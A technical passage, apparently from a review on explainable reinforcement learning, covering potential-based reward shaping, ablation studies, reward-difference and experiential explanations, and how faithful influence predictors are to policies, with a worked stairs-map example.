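The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the line. After T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. The end term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero. It also disappears in a run that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every run then yields exactly −Φ(s₀), and so does the average:

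Q_F^π(s, a) = −Φ(s)

The right-hand side contains neither the action nor the policy, so the shaping reward adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state. Leaving it out therefore can't change how the actions rank. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the same shift holds for Q-values that include an entropy bonus, the kind that SAC uses.

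On the stairs map, let S have a potential of 5, A a potential of 6, the four stops on the long route 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the end points 0. The short route then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4 on the first move and 0.9 × (0 − 6) = −5.4 on the second, discounted back to S. These sum to −5, as do the shaping rewards for the five moves of the long route. The robot's totals fall to 0.4 for the short route and 1.561 for the long route, so the long route's lead is still 1.161.

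The exact form of the shaping bonus matters. If the designer left out γ and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the shaping values would be −4.4 for short and −2.466 for long. The bonus would then favour long by 1.934, enough to make the robot take the long route even if falls carried no penalty.

The condition that final states have zero potential is just as easy to miss. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a constant reward c per move corresponds to a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per move corresponds to a potential of 10 everywhere. In a task that never ends, this penalty has no influence on the choice. The stairs map has end points, so a potential of 10 everywhere breaks the condition. The penalty lowers the return of short by 1.9 and that of long by 4.095, and the robot switches to short.

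Klassen also retells a case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential-based reward, an agent can't make a net gain by going in a loop. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of shaping reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

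The shaping reward can still be useful. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward, while the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if their policies depend only on differences between Q-values, as greedy policies and the usual exploration policies do.

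On a problem small enough for a table, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to changing the agent's initial values. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where an agent must first find a goal by chance. If the initial values are too low, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. High initial values keep the growth polynomial when moves have no random outcomes. A shaping reward can therefore affect training without influencing the finished agent, as with the bonus on the route full of dead ends.

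During training, a separately learned shaping component can differ between actions because the agent has tried some actions more often than others. The component's influence on the agent's choices should fade as the estimates settle. MacGlashan and colleagues found that several shaping rewards in their lander task kept a large influence. If those rewards were exactly potential-based, only errors in the learned values could explain this.

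The equivalence with starting values also assumes a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews many methods that revise the shaping signal as the agent learns. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, potentials that change over time still do not change the best policy, but no choice of starting values reproduces their effect on learning.

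### A penalty that works through later choices

Removal influence and training effect can also give conflicting results for an ordinary penalty. We can show this by adding a state P one move before S. At P, the robot can either take an immediate prize of 6.2, which ends the episode and counts as goal reward, or move to S and earn nothing for that move.

| Action at P | Current value | Stairs left out, later policy fixed | After retraining without the stairs penalty |
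|---|---|---|---|
| take the prize | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| move to S | 0.9 × 6.561 = 5.905 | 5.905 | 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 |

The robot takes the prize at P. If it moved to S instead, it would then take the long route, where it can't fall. The stairs component is therefore zero for both actions at P, and the penalty has no removal influence there. An agent trained without the penalty would take the short route from S. For that agent, moving to S is worth 6.48, so it would leave the prize behind. As in the earlier example with the action "careful", the penalty affects the current choice by changing a later one.

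The ideal version of the influence metric would detect this because it compares two fully optimised policies. The one-step and gradient versions can't, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge.

The error can also go the other way, with the penalty having removal influence at S but no training effect on the choice there. Suppose that, after the first move of the long route, the robot could cut through to the goal, succeeding with probability 0.85 and otherwise landing on the stairs. With the penalty, cutting through is worth 8.5 − 1.5 = 7, less than the 7.29 for staying on the route, so the robot stays on the route. Leaving out the penalty at S still makes short look better than long, at 7.2 against 6.561. But an agent retrained without the penalty would cut through, which would make long worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, so it would still choose long.

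On a small map, repeating the one-step removal finds the optimal policy without the penalty. In the first round, the robot at S (with no way to cut through) switches to short. Recalculating the values for this new policy raises the value of the move at P to 6.48, and in the next round the choice at P changes too. This is policy iteration, a standard way to find an optimal policy. On a large problem, each round requires accurate values for behaviour the agent has never practised, so the procedure amounts to a second training run.

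### Training again without a source

For an agent with nine reward sources, like the lander, removing each source in turn takes at least nine extra training runs, and more to allow for chance differences between runs. Ten runs with the full reward and ten with each source missing make 100 in total. Removing one source at a time would still miss sources that can each produce the same choice without the other, like the stairs and noise penalties. Testing every combination of the nine sources would require 512 versions of the reward.

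Robotics researchers often retrain an agent several times, leaving out a different reward term each time, in what is called an ablation study. In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) did this with eleven reward terms for a simulated four-legged robot that crosses gaps and climbs boxes and stairs. Each training run takes about four hours on one NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics card, so all eleven take up to two days.

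The results of four robots trained with the full reward set the normal range, with completion rates of about 87 per cent or higher. When either the penalty on torque or the penalty on abrupt changes of action was removed, the robot almost never finished the course. Without the collision penalty, it finished 45 per cent of the time. Removing the penalty on changes in torque made no clear difference, perhaps because its coefficient was a million times smaller than that of the action-change penalty. Removing the penalty on joint acceleration left the completion rate within the normal range but raised torque use above its normal range, so the completion rate alone would not have shown the effect.

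The evidence is strong for the largest effects and weak for the small ones. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues used a 90 per cent prediction interval, so about one unaffected result in ten should fall outside it by chance. They acknowledge considerable uncertainty because they used four base models, trained for a quarter as long as their longest run. Small differences also need caution in *PGTT* (2025), a study of legged robots on rough terrain. Removing a reward for the timing of the robot's steps cut its success rate on stairs from 83.4 to 75.5 per cent. Removing a foot-contact penalty cut it only to 82.6 per cent, which ordinary variation between runs might explain.

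The effect of a source also depends on which others are present. *MAPL* (2026) trained a legged robot on different subsets of three rewards, for velocity, stability and smoothness. Training on velocity alone produced almost no useful walking, but adding velocity to smoothness sped up learning and raised the final return. All three together achieved nearly twice the return of the best pair. No single number could describe the effect of velocity in all of these cases. In *RuN* (2025), removing the task reward made a humanoid robot better at imitating natural motion, but the robot failed at the task.

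Some of these effects come from what the agent experiences during training. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) removed selected components from three reward functions, and performance fell by 19, 83 and 51 per cent. Agents that kept the components also discovered critical states sooner. The method also applies outside robotics. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) retrained a tool-using language model without the reward for picking the right tool, and its combined score on three benchmarks fell by about nine points.

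*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) applies the same logic to parts of a robot's action instead of its reward. The study trained five policies from scratch, each with one group of actions held at a neutral value during training so that the remaining groups could adapt. Switching a group off after training would have tested how well the finished policy performs when it suddenly loses that group.

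Most ablation studies compare average scores, which don't show whether a particular choice changed. Two policies can earn the same score and act differently in state P. To measure the effect of training there, a researcher has to put both agents in P and compare their actions. But this comparison fails in states that one agent rarely visits. A robot retrained without the stairs penalty soon stops taking the long route, so its choices along that route may be due more to lack of practice than to the missing penalty.

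## How are split rewards turned into an explanation of an action?

Someone watching the robot at S would probably ask why it took the long route when the short one reaches the goal sooner. The component values contain most of the answer, but they are just numbers, one for each pair of source and action. Researchers have found several ways to turn these values, or the outputs of influence predictors, into explanations a person can read.

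### Subtracting one action from another

Juozapaitis and colleagues start by taking the difference between two actions for each source. They call the result a reward difference explanation, or RDX. It answers the question "why a₁ rather than a₂?":

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for choosing a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. If a₁ is long and a₂ is short, the differences at S are +1.8 for the stairs and −0.639 for the goal. A bar chart of these differences lets a user see that the robot gives up a little goal reward to avoid a larger expected loss on the stairs.

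Such a chart gets harder to read as sources are added, and an agent that learned to play the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a two-part minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the most important reasons.

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds d, the total size of the disadvantages. A program can find this set by adding advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds d. At S, d is 0.639 and the stairs' advantage is 1.8, so MSX⁺ contains only the stairs.

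The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why the choice needs every reason in MSX⁺. The program drops the smallest advantage from MSX⁺ and calls the sum of the rest v. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. At S, dropping the stairs leaves v = 0, so MSX⁻ contains the goal.

With only two sources, nothing gets shorter. Suppose instead that a robot compares two corridors on six sources:

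| Source | Difference in favour of the chosen corridor |
|---|---|
| Stairs | +5 |
| Collisions | +4 |
| Noise | +1 |
| Goal | −3.5 |
| Battery | −3 |
| Wear | −0.2 |

The disadvantages add up to 6.7. The stairs' advantage of 5 doesn't outweigh them, but the stairs and collisions together come to 9, so these two form MSX⁺. Removing collisions leaves 5, which the disadvantages in MSX⁻ must exceed. The goal's 3.5 is too small, but the goal and battery together come to 6.5, so they form MSX⁻. The explanation leaves out noise and wear.

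When the chosen action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues describe both sets as empty. Their formula, however, keeps one advantage in MSX⁺, because the sum must be strictly greater than d even when d is zero.

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) had proposed a similar idea with a stricter test, which assumes that every reason left out of the explanation takes its worst possible value. This makes explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the values the agent predicted, because its preference depends on those.

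### Sufficient reasons and decisive ones

A source can be sufficient for a choice without being necessary. In the earlier example where a fall also makes a noise, the stairs and the noise each favour long by 1.8. Either one outweighs the goal's 0.639, so MSX⁺ contains only one of them. Juozapaitis and colleagues break exact ties alphabetically, which would select noise. A user might then think the fall itself didn't matter. The removal test again gives no credit to either penalty, while the full RDX shows both.

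Like removal influence, an RDX misses effects that work through later choices. If A has the action "careful", the RDX for long over short is +0.656 for the goal and zero for the stairs, even though the stairs penalty makes short slower.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried their explanations on the lunar lander, whose reward they split into eight sources. Four were shaping rewards, for the craft's angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. When the craft was near the pad and the agent fired its main engine instead of doing nothing, they expected the crash penalty to matter most. They were surprised to find that the MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and they saw the same pattern at other decision points. Exactly potential-based shaping cancels out of every difference between the values of two actions. Either the shaping therefore had another form or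 the learned values were inaccurate, and an RDX can't distinguish between these causes.

An RDX can also describe a choice accurately when the predictions behind that choice are wrong. The lander learned to crash when trained with HRA, the rule that values each source as if the agent will always take the best action for that source. Shortly before one crash, its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing because it predicted that this would avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The agent did base its choice on those predictions, but they were poor. Some penalties even had huge positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam had produced small positive values, which later updates amplified.

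### A sentence from two simulated paths

Alabdulkarim and colleagues produce experiential explanations by comparing two paths and giving the result as a sentence. The user proposes a different action and asks why the agent didn't take it. A simulator then runs the episode to its end twice from the current state, starting once with the agent's action and once with the user's, and follows the agent's policy after that. The user can also specify several actions or a complete path.

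Next, a program looks up the outputs of the influence predictors, called influence values, along both paths. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but play no part in choosing its actions. The influence value U_c(s, a) estimates how much reward source c could yield after action a in state s, counting penalties as positive amounts and assuming whatever behaviour collects the most. For the aggregated version of the explanation, the program takes the highest influence value in each state and averages these values over the path τ:

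mean influence of c = (1/|τ|) Σ_{s in τ} maxₐ U_c(s, a)

Here |τ| is the number of states on the path. The program assigns each source to the path where its mean is higher and leaves out sources whose means are similar on both paths. The designer also gives each source a short description, such as "fall down stairs", and a template turns these descriptions into sentences such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The words "fear" and "feels" come from the template, and the calculation only compares two averages.

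On the original stairs map, a perfectly accurate stairs predictor would give A a value of 10, because stepping sideways there leads to a certain fall, and S a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The later stops on the long route would get 0, since no stairs are in reach. With an equally accurate goal predictor, the means would be:

| Source | Short (S and A) | Long (S and four stops) |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | (9 + 10) / 2 = 9.5 | (9 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.8 |
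| Goal | (7.2 + 8) / 2 = 7.6 | (7.2 + 7.29 + 8.1 + 9 + 10) / 5 = 8.32 |

The stairs row leads to the right explanation, that the short route passes close to the stairs. It would do so even if the simulated robot happened to reach the goal safely, because the predictor gives A a high value whether or not the robot falls on that run. This is an advantage over reporting only what happened in the simulation.

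The goal row is misleading because long has the higher mean, but short has the higher expected goal reward (7.2 against 6.561). Long's mean is higher because most of its stops lead to a guaranteed prize. A sentence based on both rows would make the long route look better in every respect, even though the robot gives up some goal reward by taking it.

For more complicated tasks, Alabdulkarim and colleagues use a local version that covers only the action in question and the five steps after it. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where a single action such as fetching wood can take many moves. For each path, the program collects the source with the highest influence value in each state. If both paths give the same set of sources, it uses the three with the highest mean values instead.

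In one example, an agent called Jade gets wood from a sparse forest. The explanation lists Jade's next priorities as a table, a stone pickaxe and stones. If Jade had gone to the dense forest instead, the list would have been a wooden pickaxe, Jade's health and dangerous zombies. The user can infer that the dense forest is riskier.

The rewards in Crafter differ greatly in size. Finding a diamond earns 50, while the rewards for the other achievements are between -1 and 1. The researchers therefore standardise the influence values before comparing them. A source then ranks first if its value is unusually high for that source, even if it contributes little to the agent's total.

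The health predictor keeps the sign of its rewards, which creates another problem. If the program ranks health by these signed values, a high rank means the agent could gain health, so the template's phrase about fearing for its health is backwards.

### What a sentence without amounts leaves out

Alabdulkarim and colleagues call their comparisons qualitative. The sentence gives a source and a direction, such as more danger from the stairs on one path, but no amount, which makes it easy to read. One of the alternatives in their study gave users the average Q-values of the two paths, 9.84 and 9.66, which don't identify the stairs or anything else a user could act on.

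But without amounts, a user can't tell a slight preference from an overwhelming one. The sentence also doesn't show how likely a fall is, or how much goal reward the robot gives up to avoid one.

Directions alone may not explain the choice. Suppose the stairs penalty were only 2. The short route would be worth 7.2 − 0.36 = 6.84, more than the long route's 6.561, so the robot would take it. If a user asked why it didn't go the long way, comparing the means would not help. The short route would still have the higher mean for the stairs, 1.9 against 0.36, and the lower mean for the goal, so both comparisons would favour the long route. The RDX for short over long would explain the choice, because the +0.639 for the goal outweighs the −0.36 for the stairs.

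### When the agent expects each reward

A component value also combines rewards that arrive at different times. In an example by Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent’s Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. Its discount factor is 0.95. The Q-values are close, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, but they come from very different sequences of rewards:

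| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both paths yield 4 before discounting, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner.

To produce such a sequence, the agent's network has N + 1 outputs for each action instead of one. The first N give the discounted reward expected on each of the next N moves, and the last covers everything later. The outputs add up to the Q-value for the same reason that component values do. The first output is trained on the reward the agent has just received. Each later output is trained on the previous output's value in the next state, because a reward three moves away will be two moves away after the next move.

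Towers and colleagues added these outputs to trained deep Q-networks for Atari games and retrained them, with little effect on their scores. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine moves, and its predictions were more spread out further ahead. In Seaquest, it predicted that firing would bring one reward earlier than waiting would, with almost no difference after that. Waiting would therefore only have delayed the reward, which a small gap between two Q-values wouldn't have shown.

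Towers and colleagues split rewards by time alone and suggest adding reward sources in future work. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split them both ways. If R_{h,c} is the reward expected from source c after h further moves, then

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_h γʰ Σ_c R_{h,c}(s, a)

They also predict the probability of events, such as running out of fuel, at each future step. If an event always carries the same reward, multiplying that reward by the probability gives the expected reward. The user sees how likely each reward is as well as its expected value.

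The test case is a simulated taxi that receives a reward of 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off. It loses 1 per move and 100 for running out of fuel. Traffic blocks one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger after four or five steps and finish after nine or ten. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until step 18 or later. The explanation shows the fuel level at which the taxi changes its plan and the risk from traffic, which an observer might not know about.

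Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact probabilities, which they could calculate for this small map. The mean squared errors were below 0.001, and they call the explanations reliable. But the largest error in a predicted probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the taxi chose, depending on the event, and from 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it rejected. Explaining why the taxi didn't take another action depends on the predictions for rejected actions, so a user could occasionally get a badly wrong explanation.

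Simulating the future is an alternative to learning these predictions, but Ruggeri and colleagues object to a common version that follows only the most likely path. On the stairs map, the most likely result of choosing short is a safe arrival. Splitting the reward along that path alone would give short 9 from the goal and nothing from the stairs, so the robot's choice of long, at 6.561, would look like a mistake. Averaging over many simulated runs avoids this problem but requires an accurate simulator. Experiential explanations also need a simulator or a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows each action. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that small errors in such models build up over a long simulated path.

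### Which part of the scene matters to each source

A user may also want to know what in the scene gave a source its value. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot arm that picks up objects of a certain shape in a set order of colours. Each action is an attempt to grasp at one pixel of the camera image. The robot learns one map of values for colour and another for shape, and it grasps at the pixel with the highest sum. A user can see from the maps which objects have high values for colour and which have high values for shape.

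In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube, worth 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, over a red cube, worth 0.017 for colour and 0.745 for shape. The blue cube was worth 0.540 more for colour and 0.229 less for shape, so the robot chose it for its colour.

The system can also answer the simpler question of why the robot chose an action by naming that action's largest component value. This answer is less reliable. At S, for example, the system would explain the action long by naming the goal, although the robot prefers long because of the stairs.

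Finding the relevant parts of a state is harder when the sources don't correspond to visible properties. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns a filter, called a mask, for each source. A mask keeps some parts of the state and hides the rest. The masks should keep enough information to predict the rewards and as little else as possible, with minimal overlap.

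One motive for learning masks was a mistake in an ordinary heat map for the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer fills holes and hits a gopher to protect carrots. The map for the hole-filling reward highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward but doesn't cause it. The learned masks instead followed the farmer and the gopher. In the R-Mask version, the network learned from only the total reward, and the researchers checked by hand which mask belonged to which source.

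To test whether the masks left out anything important, the researchers compared the agent's choices from the masked state with its choices from the full state. The choices matched 85 per cent of the time in Gopher but only 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the requirements that masks be small and separate, agreement fell to 80 per cent in Gopher and rose to 88 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. A small, separate mask in Ms. Pac-Man could therefore mislead a user about what the agent needs to see. The reward sources in that game are also harder to separate, because the player has to eat an energy pill before it can eat ghosts for points.

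### Answers from a language model

Because templates can't produce answers to follow-up questions, the robot-arm researchers gave a large language model the component values and a description of the task, then let users ask about the agent's choice in their own words. The designer still had to split the reward beforehand.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also leaves that step to a language model. It uses GPT-4.1 in five roles. A coordinator picks the right explanation tool for a question, and an explainer describes the results. A coder writes any programs needed, an evaluator checks them, and a debugger suggests corrections. When a user asks what the agent is trying to achieve, the coder rewrites the reward function's program to return each part of the reward as a separate, named value. A simulation then shows when each part arrives.

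The test system has four connected water tanks and two pumps. Its reward penalises errors in the levels of the two lower tanks and abrupt changes to the pumps. When asked about the agent's aim at one moment, the explanation system answered that the agent was accepting some extra pump effort to bring the second tank quickly to its target level.

Besides a single different action, users can propose "more conservative" behaviour, which the system produces by smoothing the agent's actions, or a simple on–off controller, which the coder has to write. The system simulates the alternative for a chosen period, returns control to the agent, and compares the results.

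The reported accuracy is high but covers only part of this process. Across 90 questions and ten repetitions, the coordinator chose the right type of tool 97.5 per cent of the time when its instructions included examples, and 96.6 per cent without them. These percentages don't measure whether the explanations were true. Kim and colleagues also counted failures when the coder wrote alternative controllers, and found that the debugger greatly reduced them. They give no accuracy for splitting the reward, and they judged the written explanations only by discussing examples.

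A program could easily check that the separate rewards add up to the original reward at every step, as they must. This would catch a missing term or a wrong sign, but not a misleading name or a split that adds up without matching the designer's intentions, so a person who knows the task would still have to read the rewritten code.

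## How well do the predictors match the policy they explain?

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their influence predictors, meaning the degree to which an explanation reflects what determines the agent's choices. They did so because the agent never uses these predictors, so an error in an influence value can make the explanation wrong without affecting the agent's performance. In SAC-D, the policy learns from the component values, so an error in one can also harm the agent's behaviour.

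### The reported figures

Their main test uses the predictors as a stand-in for the policy. For every action in a state, it adds up the influence values of the positive sources and subtracts those of the negative sources. The action with the highest result is the predicted one:

predicted action = argmaxₐ ( Σ U_positive(s, a) − Σ U_negative(s, a) )

A second version replaces the subtraction with a support vector machine, a classifier trained to predict the agent's action from the influence values. The researchers tested both versions in Crafter and in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. In MiniGrid, the agent earns up to 1 for reaching a green square and loses 1 for stepping on a dangerous object. In Crafter, the researchers also compared the combined influence values with the agent's own value for each state.

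| Test | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction picks the agent's action | 72% | 73.35% |
| Classifier picks the agent's action | 76% | 69.61% (4 movement actions), 60.71% (all 11 actions) |
| Subtraction, where an influence exceeds 0.1 | 83% | – |
| Average error of the combined values | – | 3.13% |

The MiniGrid figures are the same in the preprint and the 2025 journal version. Agreement rose above 90 per cent at higher thresholds. At thresholds of 0.2 and above, the goal predictor alone matched the agent's action every time. Alabdulkarim and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is very high when decisions matter most.

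### What agreement can establish

A score of 72 per cent means little without a baseline. Crafter's classifier scores 60.71 per cent, far above the 9 per cent that Alabdulkarim and colleagues give for a random guess among 11 actions. But agents rarely use all their actions equally often. If an agent walked forward in 60 per cent of states, always guessing "forward" would be right 60 per cent of the time, and a predictor that scored 72 per cent would make only 30 per cent fewer errors. The researchers don't report a baseline that always guesses the most common action.

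Agreement can also understate how well the predictors match the policy. When the goal lies diagonally across an open room, going up first and going right first may be equally good, yet the test counts an error if the predictors favor one and the policy takes the other. Weighting each error by the lost reward would separate harmless mismatches from serious ones.

Agreement probably rises at higher thresholds because they select states close to the goal, where almost any competent agent walks straight to it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues call a state critical if at least one influence exceeds 0.1. But the MiniGrid predictors use a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.125 if it comes on the fourth move and as 0.0625 if it comes on the fifth. If the predictors are accurate, an influence above 0.1 means that a source is at most four moves away, and an influence above 0.2 means at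 most three. Perfect agreement so close to the goal is weak evidence, and users may care more about earlier choices, like the robot's choice of route at S.

States above the 0.1 threshold cover at least 20 per cent of the environment. If they cover exactly 20 per cent and every state counts equally, agreement in the remaining states is about 69 per cent.

The classifier's score is harder to interpret, because a classifier can predict the agent's actions from information the agent didn't use to choose them. Two influence values partly reveal where the agent is, as the distances to two landmarks would, so the classifier can learn what the agent usually does in each place. Because Crafter's map never changed, the distances to a few arbitrary rocks might also predict the actions. A good control would train the same classifier on such distances, or on the outputs of untrained predictors, and measure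 how much better it does with the real influence values.

Action agreement is a common measure in this field. *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) both use it under the name of fidelity:

F = (number of states where both policies choose the same action) / (number of states tested)

Both works build a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate a trained one. Agreement on the action is a suitable measure for them because the explanation is itself a policy. Influence predictors instead explain a choice by attributing it to a source of reward, and agreement on the action doesn't test whether that attribution is correct.

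*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks measures of faithfulness down into the comparisons they make, how they assess each one, and how they combine the results. Measures can rank the same explanations differently. In MiniGrid, changing only the states in the comparison raised agreement from 72 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

### A correct total with incorrect parts

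The error of 3.13 per cent in Crafter looks like much stronger evidence, but it concerns only the total. On the stairs map, many pairs of values for short add up to the correct 5.4:

| Values for short | Goal | Stairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True component values | 7.2 | −1.8 | 5.4 |
| Both parts exaggerated | 10.2 | −4.8 | 5.4 |
| Stairs ignored | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |

If the values for long are correct, every row also predicts the right action, because 5.4 is less than 6.561. But the rows would give very different explanations. The exaggerated values make the stairs favour long by 4.8 instead of 1.8. If the stairs are ignored, the robot appears to choose long because it offers more goal reward, when it actually offers less.

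Adding any amount to one source's prediction and subtracting it from another's leaves the total unchanged. Crafter has 15 predictors, so checking their total gives one equation for 15 unknowns in each state.

The match is still some evidence that the predictors learned well. Each one received only its own rewards, so training did not push their total towards the agent's value, and unrelated errors would be unlikely to cancel across many states. But errors can partly cancel when they have a common cause. For example, if all the predictors overestimate how long an episode will last, they overestimate both the rewards and the penalties still to come. SAC-D's predictions for the four-legged Ant had errors of this kind.

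The test is also insensitive to errors in most sources, because a diamond's reward is 50 and any other achievement's is at most 1. With Crafter's discount factor of 0.95, a diamond about ten moves away contributes roughly 30 to the agent's value. An error of 3.13 per cent would then be about 0.9, nearly as much as the largest possible reward for building a table, so the table predictor could be badly wrong without the total looking wrong. The total is more useful for checking choices with a wide margin. In one scenario from the user study, the agent's value was 6.99 for getting wood from the sparse forest and 5.59 for getting it from the dense forest. An error of 3 per cent, or about 0.2, would not reverse that preference.

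The close match is also less surprising given how the Crafter predictors learn. Each has its own critic, which learns from the actions the agent took and uses the agent's discount factor. Based on Alabdulkarim and colleagues' description, the critics should estimate the reward expected under the agent's own policy. If so, their values add up to the agent's value, apart from learning errors, because value is linear in reward. The MiniGrid predictors' values are instead based on taking the best action for each predictor's own source. Those values needn't add up to the agent's even after perfect training, so the Crafter result can't be assumed to hold for MiniGrid.

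The comparison covered nine test runs by one trained agent on one map, each from a different starting point. Errors ranged from 2.45 to 3.82 per cent across these starting points, but the comparison did not test how much they would vary between maps or between separately trained agents. All nine runs followed the agent's own choices, whereas an explanation also needs influence values for the user's alternative path, where the agent may have had little practice.

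### Where the errors come from

One cause of disagreement between the predictors and the policy is that the agent rarely visits some states. The agent chooses where to go, so the predictors learn most about the places it prefers. Alabdulkarim and colleagues give this as the reason agreement is lower away from the rewards.

The training settings in MiniGrid may add to the problem. The agent trained for about 1.22 million steps, while each predictor learned from a memory that held only 50,000 of them. If new experiences replaced the oldest ones, as is usual, the last updates used only about the most recent 4 per cent of the agent's history. By then a competent agent has mostly stopped stepping on dangerous objects, so the memory contains few examples of the events that the predictor for dangerous objects has to learn.

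In MiniGrid, the agent and its predictors use different discount factors, which causes errors that more training can't remove. The agent uses 0.99 and the predictors use 0.5, so a reward of 1 on the tenth move counts as 0.91 for the agent but only 0.002 for a predictor. Far from any source, the predicted values of different actions differ by only a few thousandths, so a tiny error in a network's output can change the predicted action. In Crafter, the agent and predictors both use 0.95.

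A neural network also has to generalise from states it has seen to similar ones. The MiniGrid agent's input is an image of only the part of the grid in its field of view. Two positions can produce the same image but be at different distances from a danger outside it. A network with no memory must give both positions the same value, even if their true values differ.

The agent's actions may not follow its value estimates closely either. Both agents in the study learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. A parameter, λ, sets how much the actor's updates rely on the critic. At 0 they rely on the critic's forecast after one move, and at 1 they use the full rewards collected over many moves, with the critic only as a baseline. λ was 0.95 in MiniGrid and 0.65 in Crafter. Both agents therefore have the weaker link between values and decisions that MacGlashan and colleagues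 warn about.

The 3.13 per cent figure measures how closely the predictors match the agent's critic, but the actor chooses the actions, so the figure is limited evidence that the predictors match the policy. In the same environment, the subtraction test conflicted with the agent's action in more than a quarter of cases. The subtraction also needs a value for each action, but a critic of this kind gives only one value per state. Alabdulkarim and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the action values in Crafter.

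### Testing each part separately

A direct test compares the prediction for each source with the discounted reward the agent later collects from it. MacGlashan and colleagues did this for their lunar lander. Most predictions matched the observed returns well, but the prediction for the landing reward stayed flat near the end of the episode while the actual return kept changing. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before it gave the reward, and the agent's observations stayed the same during the wait, so the network couldn't tell how much of it remained. When the researchers added an input for how long the craft had been still, the predictions improved markedly.

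One run is not enough to check a prediction when the outcome is random. On the stairs map, short gives a discounted stairs return of −9 on one run in five and 0 on the others. The average of 100 runs would typically miss the true −1.8 by about 0.36. That is accurate enough to show that a prediction of −4.8 is wrong, but not to detect an error of 0.1. To test an action that the agent normally rejects, the researcher has to force that action once and then let the agent follow its own policy.

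The comparison is valid for component values, and probably for the Crafter predictors. It would not be a fair test of the MiniGrid predictors, because they don't assume the agent's own policy.

In a small world, a researcher can check the predictors exactly, without random runs. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation for each source is one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve these equations together, even for states the agent rarely visits. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared learned values with exact ones in Cliffworld. For influence predictors, a researcher could also solve the version that counts penalties as positive amounts and assumes each source's own best actions. This would separate training error from the gap between the most a source could yield and what the agent can expect from it. Suppose a trained predictor gave short a stairs influence of 8.4, and the exact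 influence is 9. Training would account for the error of 0.6, and the predictor's definition would account for the much larger difference between 9 and the expected loss of 1.8.

Even accurate value predictions don't show that the agent acts on them. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that value estimates represent an agent's beliefs, not ground truth. If the agent's own critic exaggerated the danger on the stairs, a separate predictor that learned the correct danger would misrepresent what the agent believes. Testing for such a mismatch requires changing something and watching how the agent responds.

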